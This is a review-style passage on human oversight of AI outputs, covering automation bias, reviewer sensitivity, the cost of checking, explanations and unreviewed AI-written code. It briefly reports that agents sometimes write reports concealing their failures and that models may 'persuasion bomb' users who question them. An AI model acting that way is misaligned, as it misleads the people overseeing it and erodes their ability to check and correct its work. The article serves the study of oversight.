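*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to review a student exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had, a kind of label that the trial by Qazi and colleagues lacked. The exercise's five answers were each clearly marked as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out a fair score. The fair score was 8 for half of the teachers, which made the suggested score too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too lenient.

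The table shows how far the teachers' own scores were from the fair one, on average.

| Suggested score | Colleague's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. With statistical controls, the difference was 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. The label made no clear difference for the lenient score. The confidence interval for that score included an effect as large as the one for the harsh score, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the score was harsh.

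The results partly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The suggested score was three points off, and teachers who believed it came from a colleague left nearly half of that error in place. Labeling the score as AI-generated added a fraction of a point to the remaining error. But no teachers graded the exercise without a suggested score, so some of the remaining error may reflect their own habits, such as giving credit for effort.

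It's less clear why the direction of the error mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, especially in an AI. In their analysis, most of the label's effect came through how able the teachers thought the grader was. However, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own score, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

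Teachers' extra deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among those who reported high technological literacy, held postgraduate degrees or were under 51. The estimates for the different groups overlap, so the comparison is tentative, but it doesn't suggest that people who know more about technology catch more of its errors.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Reviewers might learn to distrust a faulty AI if they could see the results of following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

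The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

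| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians who followed the labels made them look accurate. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group to discover that the labels meant nothing. This could happen in a real hospital if staff gave better care to the patients an AI had identified as likely to benefit.

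This can't explain the second experiment, in which the same share of patients recovered whether or not they were given the drug. The physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. In both experiments, their ratings for that group were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Perhaps many of them thought only of the patients who took the drug and recovered, and not of those who would have recovered without it. Following the AI made this mistake easier, because a physician who treats nearly everyone in a group has few untreated patients to compare them with.

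Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug, and medicine trains them to follow classification systems that others have tested. Nobody had told them that this one was experimental. Their initial trust therefore made sense, but these reasons don't explain why they rated a useless drug as fairly effective after 60 patients.

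The experiments also do not isolate an effect of AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was predicted how often they gave the drug.

### People who rely on AI too little

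Other experiments have found the opposite, that people give AI predictions too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people who checked facts online with the help of AI predictions did this mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. An earlier experiment by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

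Suppose a reviewer has read a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and now puts the odds at 3 to 1 that it is true. An AI, using independent information, puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is false. If both are well calibrated, the combined odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, which means a 25% chance that the claim is true. A reviewer can arrive at a higher figure in two ways:

- by treating the AI's 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1, which gives 3 × 1/3, or even odds;
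- by accepting the AI's 9 to 1 but treating their own 3 to 1 as 9 to 1, which gives 9 × 1/9, also even odds.

Both reviewers end up at 50%, but only one underestimates the AI. Evidence of the AI's accuracy would not help the other reviewer, who needs to learn how often their own first impressions are wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A reviewer can therefore check too little and also rely on the AI too little. They may skim the evidence because the prediction is confident, then give their own hasty impression more weight than the prediction.

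The trade magazine Medical Economics describes research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. About three quarters of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which physicians followed meaningless labels. One possible explanation is that experts override an AI when they already have a firm opinion and follow it when they don't, and the physicians in those experiments could not have had an opinion about an invented disease.

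People can also lose trust too quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described overreliance or related biases. Other studies described clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the AI at all. In some, trust fell sharply after users saw the AI make mistakes, even though the AI was still performing as well as they should have expected.

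Low use of AI outputs doesn't prove distrust. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response from anyone, so many of the unused drafts were probably unnecessary rather than bad. Use also rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. Selective use doesn't imply careful checking either. Someone who uses one draft in five could still miss most of the errors in the drafts they send, as the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues did.

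### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often reviewers accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. For example, if an AI produces 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, a reviewer might accept 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Output is right (900) | Output is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 855 (appropriate) | 90 (relies too much) |
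| Reviewer rejects | 45 (relies too little) | 10 (appropriate) |

The reviewer decides correctly on 865 of the 1,000 outputs, or 86.5%, while someone who accepted everything without looking would be right on 900. The review stops ten faulty outputs and blocks 45 good ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the ten would have done. The reviewer can barely tell good outputs from faulty ones, accepting 95% of the good ones and 90% of the faulty ones.

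The d′ used above for permission prompts comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap a lot. Sensitivity, or d′, is the difference in how suspicious the average wrong output and the average right one look, measured in standard deviations. (For detectors, "sensitivity" instead means the share of faulty outputs that they flag.) The threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer rejects it.

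The next table compares this reviewer with two others. One has the same sensitivity to faults but a lower threshold, as might happen after a general warning not to trust the AI. The other has the same threshold but much higher sensitivity. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average for correct outputs.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs blocked | Faults stopped | d′ | Threshold |
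|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 45 | 10 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| More suspicious of everything | 81% | 70% | 169 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Better at recognising faults | 95% | 36% | 45 | 64 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious in general accepts fewer outputs, both faulty and good. This reviewer stops 20 more faults but blocks 124 more good outputs, or about six for each extra fault stopped. That is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than six needless rejections, as it may when the output is a dose of a dangerous drug. For routine work, it would mostly waste time. A reviewer who gets better at recognising faults stops more than twice as many as the suspicious one and blocks no more good outputs than before.

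A general warning doesn't tell reviewers which outputs are wrong, so there is little reason to expect it to help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones unless it makes them look harder. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning with 131 people, who either sorted geometric figures or judged whether images were real or fake. Participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI, and its quality dropped partway through. Some were told to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice. This group did worse than the others, although the researchers had expected it to do better. Participants overall also reported more trust and less distrust after the advice had deteriorated, so asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out whether the tool is working.

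Warnings have worked in some experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who were warned were less likely to take on an AI's bias. Of those warned, 93% reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others, though the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. The AI was biased on a particular kind of sample, so its mistakes may have had a pattern that alert participants could learn more easily than scattered mistakes.

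Skitka also found that students taught about commission and omission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students only that they must verify every directive did not reliably reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen. None of the training reduced omission errors. The study mainly measured these two kinds of error, so it isn't clear whether the trained students got better at spotting wrong directives or just followed fewer directives of any kind.

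Information about the individual case could do more to improve sensitivity. In a second trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

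The physicians received the test result and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped. The test result was the same for every case and could mainly affect the physicians' threshold for accepting recommendations, while the ratings gave some indication of which recommendations were wrong. Physicians may also have begun to rely on the lights instead of ChatGPT. If so, they would be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when the other models also missed the error and gave it a green light.

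## The cost of checking, and aids meant to lower it

Even a reviewer who could find a fault by looking harder may decide not to look, because looking takes time and most outputs are fine. In a simple model of this choice, a reviewer checks an output when:

perceived chance of a fault × loss the reviewer would bear > cost of checking

Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 1% chance that some AI-written code contains a bug, and that a bug would mean two hours of rework. The expected loss is 1% of 120 minutes, or 1.2 minutes, so the programmer skips a check that takes five minutes. But if the whole organisation would lose 100 hours to the bug, its expected loss is an hour, and it would want the programmer to do the check even if it took most of an hour.

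For the programmer, the five-minute check is worthwhile only if the chance of a bug is above about 4% (5 minutes divided by 120 minutes). For the organisation, it is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 1,200. Between those two figures, skipping the check saves the programmer time but leaves the organisation worse off on average.

Real checks also miss some faults. If this one found only half of them, it would be worth half as much, and both thresholds would double. Reviewers have to guess the chance of a fault, and someone who has stopped checking won't find the faults that would show their guess was too low.

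Giving reviewers more to gain or lose makes them more careful, but only up to a point. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong. People with access to the AI hardly ever declined, and were right about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

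Financial stakes can also give reviewers a reason to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Reading an explanation took little time, but it could cost them money if it made them unwilling to follow the AI.

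### How programmers cut the cost of review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents at work at least weekly. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits and standing instructions in advance ("a priori control"), working out plans with them ("co-planning"), watching them work ("real-time monitoring") and examining the results ("post hoc review").

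The first two make faults less likely and can also make them easier to find. For example, developers split large jobs into small tasks, so that each change affected only a few files and took less time to read. Some wrote the core of a solution themselves and had the agent fill in the rest.

Developers rarely watched the agent as it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and some noticed trouble only from signs such as an unusually long run. This was probably good enough for small, quick tasks, but it would be riskier for a job that ran for hours.

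Much as the model predicts, the developers reviewed the agent's work more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "just run wild".

AI-written code can take longer to review than a developer's own, because the developer has to work out how it functions. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change a font size. A developer who asks the agent to fix a fault also has to read the code again, since the agent may have changed other parts. If each reading takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends an hour reading and so has good reason to let a minor fault pass.

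Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to make this manageable:

- reading the agent's plan and assuming that the agent had followed it;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming outputs and summaries for anything odd;
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

Tests are a sensible shortcut, up to a point. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault that would take up ten hours of the developer's time. Running the tests takes one minute and catches half of these faults, while reading every line takes 30 minutes and catches 80%. On average, the tests save 15 minutes per change for one minute's work, and reading saves 24 minutes for 30 minutes' work, so a developer who had to choose would run the tests.

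But code that passes these tests still has a 2.6% chance of containing a serious fault. If a fault would take up 100 hours of the organisation's time, and reading still catches 80% of whatever the tests missed, those 30 minutes of reading save about two hours on average. A developer who treats passed tests as proof will never do that reading. Agents also write some of the tests, so a misunderstanding of what the code is for can end up in both the code and the tests. One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if people made sure that the tests captured every requirement. People would then have to check the tests instead, which may or may not be easier to read.

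The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because it applies where reviewers are least able to notice mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A proper check would have required learning the language well, which might have taken more time than the agent had saved. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if their outputs agreed. This takes little effort, but agreement is informative only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

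These interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had years of programming experience. Beginners may well use the same shortcuts with less idea of when those shortcuts will fail.

### Checkpoints that take one click

Making a check compulsory doesn't change how much work it takes to do properly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues present CoSLR, a system they built to help researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which are structured surveys of the research on a question. AI agents draft the search strategy, analyse the papers and write the report. A person has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and approve the report, but each checkpoint requires only a single confirmation.

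Sixty-three people tried the system for about 15 minutes. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 35% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and 30% chose 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). They may have realized that careful checking would use up the time they hoped to save, or they may be more enthusiastic about AI in general.

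These answers record attitudes, and nobody observed whether the participants would skip the checks. Some may have taken the question to mean checking beyond the required checkpoints. Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the trust may have been deserved.

Participants did not seem to object to checking itself. About 70% wanted more chances to intervene by hand, and some asked for clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring the more demanding checks, such as opening a cited source, only at the stages where a missed error would do the most damage.

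### What an aid can change

An aid can make a check quicker or change the reviewer's estimate of how likely a fault is. Suppose 10% of AI-written summaries contain a fault that would waste an hour of the reviewer's time, and a check takes ten minutes. The table uses invented numbers to show how some aids might affect the reviewer's decision about whether to check.

| Aid | Perceived chance of a fault | Expected loss | Cost of check | Does the reviewer check? |
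|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Link to the exact source passage | 10% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Accurate risk score, riskier half of summaries | 18% | 10.8 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Accurate risk score, safer half | 2% | 1.2 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Persuasive explanation | 3% | 1.8 minutes | 10 minutes | No |

The reviewer checks every summary with the link but only half of them with the risk score, and that half contains 90% of the faults. The persuasive explanation makes the reviewer less worried, but the check still takes as long as before. If the screen showed both the explanation and the link, the explanation could even cancel the link's benefit, because a reviewer who thinks there is only a 3% chance of a fault won't spend even two minutes checking for one.

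An explanation would still be useful if it were noticeably less convincing when the AI was wrong. Language models can write fluently even in support of wrong answers, so experiments are needed to find out whether their explanations are less convincing in those cases.

### Explanations

An explanation makes an AI's output easier to check if the explanation is easier to verify than the output itself. For example, tracing a suggested route through a maze takes much less effort than solving the maze. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and then explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, and people accepted the AI's answer instead of checking.

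*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on real decisions at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In the study, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 entries to a global health challenge should go on to the next stage. Sometimes they worked without AI, sometimes they saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, and sometimes they also saw a written rationale.

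The rationale made no significant difference when the recommendation rested on factual criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. This fits the model, since a reader can check a factual claim against the entry but has little to check a matter of taste against. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. The engagement may not have caused the overrides, since evaluators who already doubted the recommendation had more reason to look into it.

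Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a recent version of the research, which concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions but narrative explanations did not. Evaluators given a rationale were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should have advanced.

An earlier version of the analysis, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported results more favorable to explanations. Evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than with none, though rationales added no further improvement. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving quality beyond that of the bare recommendations, but it's less certain that they eliminated the benefit of having a recommendation.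 The measure of quality is also debatable. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the benchmark was the opinion of four experts, and an evaluator who disagreed with them about an unusual idea could have been right.

Explanations looked better in a study of radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, and every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The table's last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI when the AI was wrong. It has ranges because the researchers separated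 correct explanations from incorrect ones.

| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the AI's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

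Radiologists may have scored higher with the step-by-step format partly because its advice was more often right. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by five points. The measured advantage over the diagnosis alone was 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2, so better advice could account for all of it. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was right.

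The result for the list of five was surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps the list looked thorough, and its first entry seemed more credible because it was ranked above four others. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong in more cases in this format, and in some of those the wrong answer may have been especially tempting.

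An AI's estimate of its chance of being right may help reviewers more than an explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only that estimate. In the revised version of their paper, the differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that no single kind works for every task.

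Explanations that give the case for and against an AI's answer have the most encouraging results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Only the two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The case against an answer gives the reviewer something specific to check, such as a date that contradicts the answer.

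*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared ordinary explanations with a related approach called evaluative AI, which presents evidence on the options instead of arguing for one, among participants reporting illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, evaluative AI protected participants' accuracy most if the AI's answer was close to correct. It did not measurably reduce excessive enforcement when the AI erred by being too broad. Only 102 people faced such errors, however, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

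### Making reviewers decide first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make reviewers think before the AI's answer can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice, after earlier studies found that explanations did little to stop people following wrong suggestions. They argued that people mostly decide by quick rules of thumb, and that a design has to interrupt this habit before an explanation can do much good. Their designs included making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and making them wait for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they also liked the designs less.

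Forcing conflicts with the checking model because it makes review take more effort. The reviewer has to do the whole task unaided every time, even when the AI would have been right. Forcing therefore has to produce much better decisions to be worthwhile, and if reviewers can choose, many will probably turn it off.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether forcing people to answer before they see an AI's recommendation helps when the AI starts to fail. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw its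 recommendation first. The other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

Accuracy fell in both groups as the AI got worse, from 81% overall in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, those who had answered first ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time, and the others 35%.

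The participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Apparently, many doubted themselves when the AI kept disagreeing with them.

At first, this was reasonable, because the researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, should disagree with it on about 22% of recordings, and the AI should be right in about six out of seven of those disagreements. But in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the same physician would disagree with it on 80% of recordings. That rate would be very unlikely if the AI were still 96% accurate.

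After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Software that recorded both answers could have counted the disagreements, so a first answer may be useful for monitoring the AI even if it doesn't help the person who gives it.

The experiment shows that reviewers who have formed an independent opinion may still abandon it. It doesn't prove that forcing makes people worse. Each group had only 24 people, the researchers had predicted the opposite result, and in the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people.

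### Critiques and evidence for people who rate AI outputs

AI companies pay people to rate model outputs and use the ratings to train later models. As the outputs get harder to judge, raters miss more errors, so the companies have built tools to help them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

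The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer false bugs than it did alone, while catching about as many real ones. These results are more than two years old and come from much weaker models, so the exact rates mean little today. But it still makes sense for the model to search a large amount of code quickly and for a person to test the few problems it reports.

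Specific critiques save reviewers more time than vague ones. If a critique identifies a line and an input that would make the program crash, the reviewer can run the program with that input and know within a minute whether the critique is right. With a vaguer critique, such as "the error handling looks fragile," the reviewer still has to read the code. Critiques don't make it faster to find faults that the critic missed, and a reviewer who reads only the lines mentioned in a critique will not find those faults.

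*Human-AI Complementarity* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared several aids for checking facts. Raters judged whether statements written by an AI were true, and help from an AI assistant made them more accurate. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. When shown only search results and evidence, they were better at trusting the assistant if it was right and doubting it if it was wrong.

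This is the combination in the earlier table, where a persuasive explanation cancels the benefit of a link. Search results spare the rater from finding sources, but the rater still has to read them to reach a verdict. If the screen already shows a verdict, the rater can skip that reading.

Hiding the assistant's verdict can also cause errors. If the assistant is right 98% of the time and the rater 85%, the rater may make more errors by ignoring correct verdicts than by following wrong ones. Showing only the evidence makes most sense when the rater can add something the assistant lacks, or when the review is meant to find the assistant's mistakes.

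### Cheaper checks and more persuasive outputs

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell a useful aid from a merely persuasive one. Most outputs are right, so almost anything that makes reviewers more accepting will raise overall accuracy. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 outputs, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
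| No aid | 720 | 40 | 780 |
| Aid that persuades | 810 | 50 | 860 |
| Aid that makes checks cheaper | 810 | 20 | 890 |

People using the persuasive aid let through ten more faults than people with no aid. Researchers who report only the last column would miss this, because both aids look like clear improvements there. It would help to know the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, how long people spend checking, and whether they open the evidence.

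The same aid can make checking easier for one person but only persuade another to accept the output. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts who had an AI's help in judging possible skin cancers tended to go along with its mistakes, which clinicians spotted more often. A clinician who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check the picture, but someone who doesn't know what an irregular border looks like can only choose whether to believe it.

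Asking the AI to defend its answer is probably the easiest way to check it, but it can be one of the worst. When people try to validate a model's output in the chat itself, the model can respond with increasingly forceful arguments until they are convinced or give up. Randazzo, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, calls this "persuasion bombing." The MIT Sloan article advises checking facts outside the chat, where the answer doesn't depend on how well the model argues.

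Even sources outside the chat can mislead if the model chose them. A model that has reached the wrong conclusion may retrieve three real documents that support it and miss a fourth that contradicts it. A reviewer who opens all three links will find every quotation accurate. Finding the fourth document requires a separate search, which takes about as much work as it did before the tool existed.

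## Time, authority and responsibility for the reviewer

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 40 hours. If an employer gives the job to one person with an eight-hour day, that person has time for only 80 proper checks and must either skip the other 320 outputs or spend 72 seconds on each of the 400. A better interface helps only if it shortens the time a proper check takes.

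The table compares some ways of using the time, based on three invented figures: a full check catches 80% of faults, a 72-second check catches 25%, and ranking the queue by risk puts half the faults in the top fifth.

| Arrangement | Outputs checked | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, full checks of a random fifth | 80 | 16% |
| One reviewer, 72 seconds on everything | 400 | 25% |
| One reviewer, full checks of the riskiest fifth | 80 | 40% |
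| Five reviewers, full checks of everything | 400 | 80% |

A quick look at everything beats the random sample if it catches more than 16% of faults. It probably does when the faults are visible at a glance, such as a letter addressed to the wrong patient, but not when the reviewer has to open a source to find them.

Checking everything takes at least five reviewers, or seven if each spends a fifth of the day on breaks, meetings and dealing with the faults they find. Full review also uses up much of the labour the system was bought to save. If a person would have taken 12 minutes to produce each output, checking it takes half that time, so a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to cut review first.

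Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops were happier concentrating on borderline grades, or on places where they knew the AI was weak, than checking every answer. This may also be a better use of their time, but their preferences don't show that it catches more errors.

### Information, authority and penalties

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. Those means include time, as well as information that doesn't come only from the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures. A reviewer can judge from an agent's summary whether it is plausible, but needs the raw log of actions to check whether it is true.

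Reviewers also need to be able to stop the work without suffering for it. Let p be the chance that an output is faulty, L the cost to the reviewer of letting a fault through, and C the cost to the reviewer of stopping a good output. Stopping is then in the reviewer's interest when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If a missed fault causes the reviewer four times as much trouble as a needless stop, the reviewer will stop any output with more than a 20% chance of being faulty. If a manager then complains about delays until a needless stop causes four times as much trouble as a missed fault, the threshold rises to 80%, and the reviewer will let through some outputs that are probably faulty. The difference between the consequences for the reviewer and those for the organisation, which discourages people from checking, can therefore also keep someone who has checked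 from acting on a likely fault.

### Code that no second person reviews

Some programmers now merge AI-written code into a project without asking a colleague to review it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests from AI agents in public GitHub projects between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, a sign of interest from other users. No human reviewer was recorded for 44.3% of the pull requests, with a margin of error of about six percentage points if the 230 are a fair sample.

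Amplifying counts a pull request as reviewed if it had a GitHub reviewer who was neither its author nor a bot. When an agent works through a developer's own account, the developer is the author, so the pull request counts as unreviewed even if the developer read every line. A review by a colleague outside GitHub isn't counted either, while a colleague's approval on GitHub is counted even if they read nothing. The 44.3% is therefore the share with no recorded second reviewer, and the share that nobody read could be higher or lower.

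Human reviewers looked at 87.5% of the pull requests from Cursor, 78.3% of those from GitHub Copilot and 33.3% of those from Claude Code. These percentages are rough because there were only 38 pull requests per agent on average, and they may reflect who uses each agent more than the agents themselves. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor. Eleven minutes leaves little time for a colleague to review a substantial change, but the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request.

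Amplifying gives no comparable figure for human-written code, so its data can't show that AI-written code gets less review. The data also exclude private projects, where employers may have stricter rules.

Other sources can't be used to check the 44.3% because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues followed only people who had submitted reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues took their bot-reviewed pull requests from those that developers had abandoned, and the survey by Pan and colleagues records how teams say they work.

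### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer with enough time and authority must still be able to recognise a fault. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, argues that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. The software handles the ordinary cases that kept the operator in practice and leaves the operator the rare and difficult ones.

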